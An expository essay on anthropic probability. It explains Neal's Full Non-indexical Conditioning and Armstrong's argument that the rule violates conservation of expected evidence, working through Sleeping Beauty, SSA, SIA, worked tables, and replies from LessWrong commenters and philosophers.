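# Armstrong's argument that Full Non-indexical Conditioning is inconsistent

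## Neal's rule and the experiment with an unknown number of subjects

Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is a rule for reasoning about how many observers like you exist. The statistician Radford Neal proposed it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) for anthropic reasoning, which deals with evidence you could have only because you exist. Under FNC, you update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, but not on the fact that this person is you. In 2019 the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued on the online forum LessWrong that the rule is inconsistent over time, because an agent who follows it can know in advance which way its probabilities will move. A puzzle about a coin and a sleeping drug illustrates most of what Neal was trying to fix.

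*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) sets out the puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. What probability should she assign to the coin having landed Heads?

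One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew beforehand that she would wake at least once, seems to learn nothing from waking. The other answer is 1/3, because over many runs of the experiment only a third of the wakings follow Heads. Elga defended 1/3 without appealing to repeated runs. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to think either Monday or Tuesday more likely, so Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she could suppose that the researchers had not yet tossed the coin, since they need the result only that night. A fair coin still to be tossed has probability 1/2 of landing Heads, so Heads-and-Monday is as probable as Tails-and-Monday. All three possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since only one of them includes Heads, the probability of Heads is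 1/3.

The dispute remains unresolved. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2024) distinguishes the camps by how Beauty should change her credence in heads when she is told it is Monday. Thirders move from 1/3 to 1/2. Standard halfers move from 1/2 to 2/3, which commits them to an odd opinion about a coin that may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers stay at 1/2, but they have to redefine conditional probability to do so.

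Beauty lacks indexical information, which is information about which observer you are or what time it is now, as opposed to what the universe contains. Two general assumptions for handling it lead to the two answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers who actually exist, called your reference class. If Beauty takes her own wakings as the class, Heads and Tails each keep probability 1/2, and the Tails half is split between two days. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by how many observers in it could be you. The Tails world has two such wakings and the Heads world has one, so Heads gets 1/3.

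The meaning of "SIA" has changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a supplement to SSA, but it now refers to his combination of the two, as the online reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption* notes. Neal calls this combination "SSA+SIA", while Armstrong calls it "SIA".

### Neal's complaint about both assumptions

Neal thought the arguments for the answer 1/3 were conclusive. But he disliked the machinery, which he called ad hoc, and above all the reference class, which he thought anyone could choose more or less as they pleased.

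Beauty's credence in Heads can depend heavily on that choice, even though the choice changes nothing about the coin. If her reference class also includes N wakings by other people, then under SSA the chance that a random waking is one of Beauty's is 1/(N + 1) if the coin landed Heads and 2/(N + 2) if it landed Tails. With N = 0 the two chances are equal, and her credence stays at 1/2. With N in the billions the second chance is almost exactly double the first, and her credence falls to about 1/3.

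The Doomsday Argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length, troubled Neal more. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and you think it equally likely that 10^11 humans will ever live or, if our descendants colonise the galaxy, 10^14. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your birth rank is a thousand times more probable in the smaller world, so your probability for colonisation falls from 1/2 to about 0.001. Neal asked whether the humans in this calculation include extinct members of the genus *Homo*, the great apes, or descendants with computers implanted in their brains. If you leave out that last group, the pessimistic conclusion may no longer follow. Bostrom had compared the choice of class to the choice of a Bayesian prior, which many statisticians accept. Neal replied that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a choice of class expresses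 at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect the probability of colonisation.

Adding SIA removes the effect. The larger world holds a thousand times as many humans, so SIA gives it a thousand times the starting weight, which cancels the penalty from SSA. The same cancellation occurs for any reference class that includes everyone who could have had your observations. If a hypothesis puts C observers in the class, and D of them have observed exactly what you have, SSA alone gives the hypothesis a factor of D/C. SIA first multiplies by C, which leaves D. Neal took this to suggest that a reference class that always drops out of the calculation is a poor way to explain why the calculation works.

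SIA has its own problem, which Bostrom called the Presumptuous Philosopher. If two cosmological theories are equally plausible on the ordinary evidence, but one has ten trillion intelligent species and the other has ten, a philosopher who reasons by SIA will prefer the first by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment could change that. Neal's rule has the same problem. He argued that such a preference may be well justified when the theories disagree about how densely observers occur, and that nobody can draw a clear conclusion when they disagree about the size of the universe. His case for FNC was therefore mostly that it reaches SIA's answers from a better starting point, so it is important to know exactly when it reaches them.

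### The rule, and the three coin flips

The starting point is a commonplace of statistics: condition on everything you know. In practice you skip what is plainly irrelevant. Nobody forecasting tomorrow's weather bothers with the name of their kindergarten teacher. When in doubt you can always put the extra fact back in, since conditioning on something truly irrelevant changes nothing. Anthropic puzzles leave people unsure what is relevant, so Neal's advice is to put in your entire set of memories. Then comes the unusual step of dropping the fact that the memories are yours. For any hypothesis H about the universe,

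P(H | your evidence) is proportional to P(H) × P(at least one observer with exactly your memories exists | H).

This uses no reference class. The second factor can express your ignorance of how things turned out, so it need not describe a random physical process.

Neal built an example to show that you ordinarily lose nothing by discarding the indexical fact. You are one of N subjects in an experiment. You don't know N, but from what you know of research budgets, you regard every value from 1 to 20 as equally likely, each with probability 0.05. The experimenters take each subject to a separate room, with no chance to see any others, and ask for three flips of a fair coin. You record heads, tails, tails (HTT). The question is what you should now believe about N.

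Suppose you update only on the fact that some subject recorded HTT. Each subject has a 1/8 chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one of n subjects does is 1 − (1 − 1/8)^n. Dividing each of these values by their sum over n from 1 to 20 gives the probability that there are n subjects, which rises from 0.0093 for n = 1 to 0.0690 for n = 20.

Neal calls this reasoning invalid for two reasons. First, you were bound to record some sequence, so the particular one you got should not change your view of N. Second, your being recruited should favour large values of N more strongly than this reasoning does.

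Restoring the indexical information fixes both faults. If the experimenters recruit n subjects from a pool of M people, the chance that they pick you is n/M. The chance that you then flip HTT is 1/8 for any n. M and the 1/8 cancel when you normalise, so the probability of n subjects is n divided by the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20, or n/210.

FNC gives the same result without referring to you. You know that a subject recorded HTT and that this subject has your age, hair colour, old school and taste in music, among other details. Let ε be the extremely small chance that any given subject fits this description. The chance that a given subject fits it and also flips HTT is ε/8, so the chance that at least one of n subjects does is very nearly nε/8. The ε and the 8 cancel when you normalise, and the result is again n/210.

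| Number of subjects n | Prior | Someone recorded HTT | All your memories (FNC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0361 | 0.0238 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0546 | 0.0476 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.0642 | 0.0714 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0690 | 0.0952 |

The repair moves the probabilities from the third column to the fourth by adding details such as your opinion of rice pudding. This is odd, because that opinion has nothing to do with the size of an experiment, and by the kindergarten-teacher principle it should make no difference. It does because FNC conditions on "some subject who recorded HTT also dislikes rice pudding" rather than on "I dislike rice pudding". The first statement is about the whole group, and a bigger group is more likely to include such a subject. So under FNC, a detail can be evidence about N even if it is irrelevant to N as a fact about you.

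### When the rule agrees with SIA

The example depends on replacing the chance that at least one of n subjects fits the description with n times the chance that a given subject does. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman 2026) states the general form, that 1 − (1 − ε)^N is approximately Nε when Nε is very small. The approximation fails outside that range. If each subject has a 1/8 chance of fitting the description, twenty subjects receive about 7.4 times the weight of one. The ratio rises to 18.2 when the chance is 1/100 and to 19.98 when it is 1/10,000, close to the 20 that the indexical calculation gives. If every subject is certain to fit the description, the ratio is 1 and you learn nothing about N.

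Once that condition holds, Neal's proof that FNC matches SIA takes only a few lines. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely beforehand, and that there are C_A observers under A and C_B under B in some suitably broad class. Each observer has a tiny chance of ending up with your memories, ε_A under A and ε_B under B.

- Under SIA, A gets weight C_A for its population, then a factor ε_A for the chance that an observer drawn from it has your memories. The product is ε_A C_A.
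- Under FNC, A gets weight 1 − (1 − ε_A)^C_A, which is approximately ε_A C_A if that product is close to zero.

The same goes for B, so both methods give A the probability ε_A C_A / (ε_A C_A + ε_B C_B). Both products have to be small, so the agreement depends on your memories being so detailed that, on either hypothesis, it was very unlikely that anyone would have them.

Neal briefly considered conditioning on the indexical fact as well, which he called Full Indexical Conditioning. He pictured each person as having a unique "essence" and somehow knowing which one it was, and he saw no reason to bring in anything so mystical. Brewer and colleagues have since revived the idea without the essences. They multiply Neal's factor, the chance that a person with Alice's memories exists, by an SSA factor, the chance that a random draw from the population picks her. If Alice is Welsh and the population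 is that of Wales and the United States, the first factor is proportional to the number of Welsh people and the second is one over the combined total. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the population, so it no longer favours large populations. They want to remove that preference because they find FNC's conclusions about life in the universe inappropriate, much like the Presumptuous Philosopher's. The second factor reintroduces the reference class, but they argue that any class large enough for the question leads to the same substantive conclusions. If they are right, Neal's main reason for avoiding indexical information is weaker than he thought. They give an intuitive case for this and leave the formal theory for later work.

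### How large a universe Neal allows

Neal says openly that for his main puzzles he considers only universes that may be very large but are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories.

Neal also estimated that the observable universe is far too small to make a duplicate of you likely. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons. If each one, with all its connections, stores a single bit of useful information, there are 2 to the power 10^11 possible sets of memories, a number with about thirty billion digits. He then supposed that every star in the observable universe has an inhabited planet, with ten billion observers in each of ten billion generations. That gives a total of 10^42 observers, a number with 43 digits.

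Neal acknowledged that FNC stops working if the universe is too large. In an infinite universe, which some inflationary cosmologies describe, someone with your memories exists with probability one whatever else is true, so conditioning on that person's existence cannot change any other probability. The problem extends to ordinary science, because in a large universe some observer has surely had a faulty instrument and read the wrong value for any given quantity. FNC can normally handle this, since someone with all your memories, including the memory of your reading, is much more likely to exist if the reading is correct. But this fails once there are enough near-duplicates of you for one of them to have made the same reading by mistake. Neal's interim policy was to ignore infinity, as everyone does in daily life, while granting that a truly infinite universe would need a more general version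 of FNC. He distrusted thought experiments that make a fantastic assumption and then reason from premises it rules out, and he suspected that puzzles about duplicates were of this kind.

But a thought experiment can stipulate a few exact copies, observers whose memories and experiences up to now are identical, without assuming a vast universe. The chance that someone has your memories then no longer grows with the number of observers.

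## Armstrong's case of identical copies that see random bits

Armstrong's 2019 post, *Anthropics: Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is inconsistent*, starts with a universe that holds either one copy of you or ω copies, where ω is a whole number greater than one. You think the two cases are equally likely. The copies never communicate, and none of them gets any evidence that the others exist. Each copy then sees and remembers a sequence of Ω random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The copies' sequences are independent, and Ω is large enough that the number of possible sequences, 2^Ω, is far greater than ω.

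Before the bits appear, FNC leaves the probability of each universe at 1/2. Someone with your memories is certain to exist in both, so that person's existence isn't evidence for either one.

Afterwards you have seen a particular sequence, s. In the small universe, the only copy had a 1/2^Ω chance of seeing s. In the large universe, the chance that at least one copy saw it is 1 − (1 − 2^−Ω)^ω, which is very nearly ω/2^Ω. (Neal's calculation for subjects who flip HTT has the same form.) The second chance is about ω times the first, so FNC now gives odds of about ω to 1 for the large universe, or a probability of about ω/(ω + 1). With ten copies, your probability rises from 1/2 to about 10/11, and with a million you are almost certain that the universe is the large one.

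The trouble is that every possible sequence s is equally probable and leads to the same odds, so before the first bit appears you know what your probability will be after the last one.

The argument depends on the copies seeing different bits. If they all watched the same broadcast of a single random sequence, the chance that someone saw s would be 1/2^Ω in both universes, and you would stay at 1/2. Under FNC, then, acquiring a long and improbable memory is not enough by itself to change your probabilities.

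### The rule that FNC breaks

Conservation of expected evidence is the requirement that your present probability equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, with each weighted by its chance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the requirement this name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derived it in a few lines. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. H is true either together with E or without it, so

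P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of your two possible later probabilities, and it must equal your current probability. So if E would raise your probability for H, the absence of E must lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates how people ignore this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear were treated as proof of guilt. The requirement is also known as the martingale condition, the name Armstrong uses in *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* (2026).

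With ten copies, your probability for the large universe is 0.5 now and will rise to about 0.909 whatever sequence of bits you see. The average of your later probabilities is therefore also about 0.909, which does not match your present probability. Armstrong calls this time inconsistency.

"Inconsistent" here means only that FNC breaks a rule tying your probabilities at one time to your probabilities at another. At any one moment, FNC gives a single answer, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The probabilities of the two universes add up to 1, and two people with the same memories and starting beliefs will agree. Someone who rejected the rule for cases with copies would find no contradiction left in the theory.

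Rejecting it leads to a sure loss, though, at least for an agent who treats FNC probabilities as fair prices for bets. Suppose each copy sells a ticket for 50 cents before the bits appear, and the ticket pays one dollar if the universe is large. After the bits appear, each copy buys an identical ticket for 91 cents. The two tickets cancel, so every copy loses 41 cents in either universe. The same number of copies make each trade, so the loss does not depend on how one adds up their winnings.

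### From no bits to ten

Armstrong gives the two ends of the process, but Neal's rule also fixes everything in between. After k remembered bits, the chance that someone has seen your sequence is 2^−k in the small universe and 1 − (1 − 2^−k)^ω in the large one. Divide the second by the first and the odds for the large universe are

2^k × [1 − (1 − 2^−k)^ω] to 1.

The table compares the results for ω = 10 with those from SIA and from SSA using the copies as the reference class.

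| Remembered bits k | FNC odds for the large universe | FNC probability | SIA | SSA over the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.998 | 0.666 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3.775 | 0.791 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 5.895 | 0.855 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 8.705 | 0.897 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 9.956 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.500 |

The odds in the second column are the expected number of different sequences that ten copies see between them. With one bit there are only two sequences, and ten copies will almost certainly see both, so the figure is just under 2. With ten bits there are 1,024 sequences and the copies seldom see the same one, so the figure is just under 10. In the small universe the expected number is always 1. So FNC in effect counts distinct sets of memories, with two copies that have the same memories counting once, while SIA counts every copy.

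This explains why FNC first gives the same answer as SSA and later the same answer as SIA. While the copies are identical, the large universe contains only one set of memories, just like the small one, so FNC matches SSA. Once every copy has seen a different sequence, there are as many sets of memories as copies, and FNC matches SIA. Armstrong notes that the match with SIA becomes exact in the limit, when finitely many copies remember infinitely many bits. In a later post, *Anthropics: different probabilities, different questions* (2021), he describes FNC as SSA with a reference class that shrinks as you observe more.

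SSA and SIA give the two universes different starting probabilities, but seeing the bits doesn't change them under either theory. Both take into account that the sequence is yours, and the chance that you in particular see s is 2^−k in either universe. SIA does have predictable shifts of its own when the number of copies changes, as Armstrong had already shown in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018).

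### Two copies and a single bit

The smallest version of the case shows where the extra probability comes from. What follows is a worked explanation and does not appear in Armstrong's post. Let the large universe hold two copies, and let each copy see one bit. Before anyone looks, the possibilities have these probabilities:

| Bits that someone sees | Small universe | Large universe |
|---|---|---|
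| Only 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Only 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Both 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If you see 0, FNC has you condition on "someone sees 0", which is true in the first and third rows. Their total probability is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8, to which the large universe contributes 3/8. Your probability for the large universe is then 3/8 divided by 5/8, or 3/5. If you see 1, you keep the second and third rows instead, and the same arithmetic also takes you from 1/2 to 3/5.

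The inconsistency comes from the third row, which remains possible whichever bit you see and occurs only in the large universe. The probabilities of "someone sees 0" and "someone sees 1" are each 5/8 and sum to 5/4 because both statements can be true at once.

Yudkowsky's derivation relied on E and not-E, which exclude each other. More generally, the law of total probability lets you recover P(H) by averaging over a set of events only if exactly one of them must happen. If you average over overlapping events, you get 5/8 × 3/5 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4 for the large universe instead of 1/2. The extra 1/4 is the probability of the row you counted twice.

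An outsider who decides in advance to ask whether anyone saw 0 will hear yes with probability 5/8 and then assign probability 3/5 to the large universe. The outsider will hear no with probability 3/8 and then assign it 1/3. The weighted average is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, which equals the prior, as it should. A copy who follows FNC, by contrast, never gets the answer that lowers the probability of the large universe. A copy who sees 1 doesn't learn that nobody saw 0, but conditions instead on "someone sees 1", which is bound to be true because that copy saw it.

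Barlow found the same confusion in a cosmological model by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki. The model's universe goes through N cycles, each red or blue, and each with probability p of containing observers. One theory makes every cycle red, and the other makes only M of them red. For the probability that "we exist and observe red", Hartle and Srednicki used the chance that some red cycle contains observers, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N on the first theory and 1 − (1 − p)^M on the second. Barlow pointed out that the corresponding chances for red and for blue can sum to more than 1, so they cannot be the chances that *we* see red and that *we* see blue. For example, if p is close to 1 and only one cycle in a thousand is red on the second theory, their formula leaves that theory's probability at about 1/2 after an observation of red, while Barlow's calculation puts it at 1/1001.

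Barlow calls "someone sees red" an improper conditioning event, meaning a weaker fact used in place of the stronger one you observed. This criticism needs care when applied to Neal, who drops the indexical fact on purpose and relies on memories so detailed that nobody else is likely to share them. Hartle and Srednicki, by contrast, wanted the probability of an indexical event and used the wrong formula for it. Barlow's own mathematics partly supports Neal, because if no two observers can make the same observation, conditioning on "someone sees y" gives exactly the answer that a thirder gets from "I see y".

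The same condition explains why the FNC column of the table levels off. Suppose you have seen s and are waiting for one more bit. "Someone sees s followed by 0" and "someone sees s followed by 1" can both be true only if at least two copies have seen s. Once most of the copies have seen different sequences, that is very unlikely, so the two events almost exclude each other and the next bit barely changes your credences. FNC reasoners can therefore foresee a shift in their credences only while there is still a fair chance that exact copies exist.

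### Overlapping evidence without copies

The problem of overlapping evidence also arises for a single observer. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an experiment with a hidden object that is either a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. You assign each possibility a probability of 1/3. A truthful friend tells you that you will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical, but not both. Whichever you learn, conditioning on it raises your probability for the green sphere to 1/2. You can predict this rise, and a bookmaker who knows no more than you do can profit from it.

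Adopting the later probability from the start doesn't fix this, because the update then raises it again. Gallow shows this with the same numbers. If the green sphere starts at 1/2, either lesson raises it to 2/3, and if it starts at 2/3, either lesson raises it to 4/5, and so on without end. The same happens with the two copies. If you start at 3/5 for the large universe because you expect to end up there, seeing the bit raises your probability to 9/13, or about 0.69. Only a starting probability of 0 or 1 would stay the same.

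A better repair, which Gallow reports, comes from the philosopher Matthias Hild. When you learn "green", you should condition on the fact that you learned "green". You will learn exactly one thing, so such facts exclude each other and the predictable rise goes away. For the copies, the matching fact is "I see 0", so Hild's repair would put back the indexical information that Neal's rule leaves out.

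Gallow's conclusion offers FNC a partial defence. He argues that situations with overlapping evidence are possible, and that two popular principles conflict in them. The first is that a rational agent never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose. The second is that the right response to evidence depends only on your earlier probabilities and the evidence you got, not on what else you might have learned instead. A defender of FNC can keep the second principle and reject the first, as some philosophers do for reasons unrelated to copies. But the defender then has to accept the 41-cent loss and explain why a predictable loss is not a sign of bad reasoning in this case.

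### Copies that forget

Armstrong's second case reverses the first. The copies have seen their long sequences of bits, and FNC has brought their probability for the large universe close to ω/(ω + 1). They then begin to forget the bits, starting with the earliest. As their memories shrink, more of the copies match one another again, and the probability of the large universe falls back towards 1/2.

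Suppose you remember only the last bit. In the small universe, the chance that someone remembers that bit is 1/2. In the large universe it is 1 − (1/2)^ω, which is almost 1 when there are many copies. The large universe therefore has a probability of about 2/3, and the small universe about 1/3. When you forget the last bit too, both probabilities return to 1/2.

At this step, Armstrong mistakenly replaces (1/2)^ω with exp(−ω/2). He cites the formula that (1 − x/ω)^ω approaches exp(−x) as ω grows, but it requires x to stay fixed, and here x is ω/2. The correct value is exp(−ω ln 2), or about exp(−0.69ω). For ten copies, (1/2)^ω is about 0.001, while Armstrong's approximation gives about 0.007. Both go to zero as ω grows, so the mistake doesn't change the odds of 2 to 1.

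This second case is a weaker objection to FNC than the first. Conservation of expected evidence assumes that you keep the evidence you have. Someone who knows how a coin landed, and knows that they will soon forget, can predict that they will go from certainty back to 1/2, and that is not a fault in any theory of probability. But forgetting the bits changes the probability of the large universe under FNC and not under SSA or SIA, where the bits were never evidence about the number of copies. Under FNC, that probability depends on how many bits the copies can remember at one time. If the large universe has ten copies, and each can remember only the latest three bits, the probability stays at 0.855 whether they have seen three bits or three million.

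## Sleeping Beauty and the replies to Armstrong's argument

Thirders already accept a predictable shift in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty gives Heads a probability of 1/2, and she knows that when she wakes she will give it 1/3. If every such shift were a sign of bad reasoning, Armstrong's objection would count against Elga and all other thirders, and FNC would be no worse off than SIA. Neal worked through the problem in detail thirteen years before Armstrong's post and accepted the shift.

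### How FNC reaches 1/3

If Beauty's two awakenings were exactly alike, FNC would leave her at 1/2, because someone with her memories wakes up however the coin lands. Neal points out that real awakenings are never exactly alike. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will differ slightly, which will affect her thoughts. The exact experience she is having now therefore has two chances to occur after Tails and only one after Heads.

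Let p be the chance that she has exactly this experience on any one day, and suppose that the two days are independent. The chance that she has it at some point is p after Heads and 1 − (1 − p)^2, or p(2 − p), after Tails. The odds for Tails are therefore 2 − p to 1, which gives

P(Heads | someone has this experience) = 1 / (3 − p).

If the fly were the only difference, and it were equally likely to crawl up or down, p would be 1/2 and Beauty's probability for Heads would be 2/5. With twenty such independent details, her probability would be within a millionth of 1/3. Neal needed only the realistic case, in which p is extremely small.

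Neal also defends 1/3 without FNC. Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at each awakening that pays her $2 if the coin landed Tails and costs her $3 if it landed Heads. If her probability for Heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. If it is 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents and accepts. Accepting earns her an average of 50 cents per experiment, since she wins twice after Tails and loses once after Heads. She can work this out on Sunday, so she will plan to accept when she wakes. A halfer who refuses on waking goes against that plan without having learned anything new. Neal finds this at least as strange as moving from 1/2 to 1/3 when nothing unexpected seems to have happened.

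Neal's other argument adds a Prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The researchers wake him on both days whatever the coin does, and they erase his memory of Monday too. If he sees that Beauty is awake, he should give Heads a probability of 1/3, because the chance of finding her awake is 1/2 after Heads and 1 after Tails. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, so Neal sees no grounds for her to disagree.

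### The sailor's child

Neal also built a parallel case with no memory loss. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands Tails, he will have a child with each of them. If it lands Heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose port comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he owns but has not read. You are his child and know about the plan. Neither you nor your mother knows whether he had a child with the other woman, and you have never seen the book. What is the probability that you are his only child?

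Neal's answer is that the probability of Heads is 1/3. After Tails, your mother was certain to have a child with the sailor. After Heads, she had one only if the book listed her city first, which had a probability of 1/2. If you later find a copy and see that your city comes first, you learn that you would have been born either way, and the probability of Heads returns to 1/2. Beauty's probability of Heads also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

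The child's probability never shifts as Beauty's does, because the child did not exist before the coin toss and so never held a probability of 1/2. Neal suggests thinking of the Beauties who wake on Monday and Tuesday as "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday. On this view, the problem is "not really about updating of beliefs as new information is received". He adds that updating is dubious anyway for someone who may have lost memories. If he is right, Beauty's probability on Sunday does not constrain her probability when she wakes.

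That explanation does not extend to Armstrong's copies. Each copy exists before the random bits appear, sits in a room watching them arrive on a screen, and forgets nothing, so if the rules for updating beliefs apply to anyone, they apply to these copies.

### Comments on Armstrong's post

Neal does not appear to have replied to *Anthropics*, Armstrong's 2019 post, but several LessWrong users did. One commenter considered the problem just the standard Sleeping Beauty paradox, and so not a special problem for FNC. The commenter also doubted that the probabilities before and after the bits refer to the same event, and suggested that the agent is answering slightly different questions at the two times. The reply was that Armstrong's case, unlike Sleeping Beauty, involves no amnesia or duplication before the new information arrives.

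The rejoinder is correct, and a comparison with SIA shows why it matters. Suppose that Beauty's awakenings are exactly alike for the first minute, and that a screen then shows her some random bits. Under SIA, her probability for Heads is 1/3 as soon as she wakes, and the bits do not change it. Under FNC, it stays at 1/2 for the first minute, falls to 2/5 after one bit, and approaches 1/3 as more bits appear. The whole FNC shift happens while she is awake with her memory intact, so a thirder can accept the change between Sunday and Monday without accepting the shift under FNC.

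The suggestion about different questions is harder to dismiss. The hypothesis "the coin landed Heads" means the same thing before and after the bits, but FNC does change the set of cases used to measure how often it is true. Another commenter made a similar but more precise complaint, that FNC gets its numbers from a precommitment nobody made.

Suppose, for example, that Beauty sees three random bits at each awakening, so there are eight possible sequences. On Sunday she promises to guess how the coin landed only if she sees one of certain sequences. The last column of the table gives the proportion of Heads among the experiments in which she guesses at least once.

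| Sequences on which she guesses | Chance of a guess after Heads | Chance of a guess after Tails | Proportion of Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 15/64 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

FNC gives Beauty the answer in the top row, whichever sequence she sees. That would be the right frequency if she had chosen one sequence in advance and answered only after seeing it. But she made no such choice, and she would have answered after any of the eight. A defender of FNC can reply that she must use all her evidence, so she may not ignore the third bit and move down to the second row. This explains why the description of her evidence should be as detailed as possible, but not why she should reason as if someone had picked that description before she looked.

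A LessWrong writer has drawn a similar conclusion, that FNC assumes self-sampling. The writer compares two requests to parents with two children. If you ask them to bring a boy if they have one, and a boy arrives, the chance that both children are boys is 1/3. It stays at 1/3 if he then mentions that he was born on a Wednesday. But if you had asked for a boy born on a Wednesday, and one had arrived, the chance would be 13/27. The parents have a boy born on a Wednesday in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't determine the probability. The writer objects that FNC treats Beauty as though someone had searched the universe for a person with exactly her experience and found one, when she only woke up and observed her own experience.

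In online discussions of such examples, Neal has agreed that it matters how you learned a fact. He concludes that how you learned it is one more thing you know, so you should condition on that too. For an ordinary Beauty, it is already part of the detailed experience that FNC uses. This reply helps less with exact copies. A copy learns its bit by looking, but FNC turns "I looked and saw 0" into "someone looked and saw 0", which again overlaps with "someone looked and saw 1".

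### Whether expected evidence must be conserved

FNC would escape Armstrong's argument if conservation of expected evidence did not apply to copies. Several people took this position in the comments on Armstrong's 2018 post, *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*. One commenter thought that giving up the principle was a fairly minor drawback. Another believed that something very close to SIA is true and that the principle fails when there are multiple observers.

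Armstrong replied that if you believe the odds are 2 to 1, and know that in a minute you will believe they are 1 to 1, then probability is no longer a coherent way to represent beliefs. He asked whether you should force your later self to keep the odds at 2 to 1 and, if not, why you think your present odds are right. One answer was that people can coherently expect their beliefs to change, for example if they know someone will brainwash them. A later self may also reach a different conclusion from the same priors because it has different evidence.

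Neither point is a strong defence of FNC. Brainwashing produces a belief that you can already see will be unjustified, whereas FNC endorses both the earlier and later probabilities. The later self does have more evidence, but you already know that this evidence will favour the large universe whatever the bits turn out to be. Appealing to new evidence does not explain why you should wait for it before changing your probability.

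Another commenter gave a better counterexample. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you if it lands Heads. If you are alive afterwards, you should be certain that it landed Tails. Yet before the toss you gave Tails a probability of only 1/2, even though you knew that any later self would be certain of it. The principle therefore needs an exception, at least for cases where the outcome determines whether you will exist to hold a belief.

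The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has argued for exceptions more systematically, using five cases against Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, including Sleeping Beauty. The principle requires you to believe now whatever you expect to believe later, provided that nothing like a blow to the head will intervene. Arntzenius concluded that credences can properly change in two ways other than by conditioning on evidence. They can shift with time, as your credence that it is Monday does overnight. They can also spread out over more possibilities. Suppose you are in Fairfax, and you know that tomorrow someone will put a perfect replica of your brain in a vat in Canberra and give it the experience of being in Fairfax. Tomorrow you will no longer be sure where you are, although nothing will have damaged your brain.

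One can accept these verdicts and still describe the changes as ordinary conditioning by treating each moment of a person as a separate reasoner who learns from earlier moments, much as one learns from a witness. A later moment can usually adopt an earlier one's beliefs unchanged. But on Monday it cannot adopt Sunday's belief that "today is Sunday", and if it might be either of two successors, it has to allow for both positions. On either description, the unusual change occurs because the later reasoner stands in a new or uncertain relation to the earlier one.

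A predictable shift in probability is not enough to refute a theory, but the usual excuses for one do not apply to Armstrong's case. The random bits do not determine who survives. Nobody makes a new copy between the first probability and the second, and nobody loses track of the time. Each copy has one successor, who knows everything the copy knew and also the sequence of bits. SSA and SIA both leave the probabilities of the two universes unchanged here, so the existence of copies does not by itself force anyone to break the principle.

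### The defence that exact copies are fantastic

A defender of FNC can instead reject the example. Real observers differ from the start, so the predictable shift has already happened for them. In the formula for Beauty, one more random bit halves p, the chance that her experience occurs on a given day. If p is already 1 in 2^100, the new bit changes her probability for Heads by less than 10^−31.

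Neal never gave this reply to Armstrong, but it fits what he wrote about Sleeping Beauty. He noted that Elga and the philosopher David Lewis, who defended 1/2, described the awakenings as if Beauty's evidence could be the same on both days. In his view, this assumption turns an experiment with one mildly fantastic feature, perfect memory erasure, into one that is arguably impossible in principle.

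Neal illustrated his general warning about fantastic assumptions with John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following a program. In one version, the person memorises the program and runs it mentally. Neal estimated that this person would need to be at least a billion times faster than a normal human and have at least a billion times as much readily available memory. We therefore can't infer much from ordinary minds about whether such a person would contain a second mind that understands Chinese.

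Armstrong's case does not obviously involve the same mistake. It assumes copies, but it does not rely on facts about ordinary people that the copies would contradict. The only candidate for such a fact is conservation of expected evidence, which SSA and SIA both satisfy in this case.

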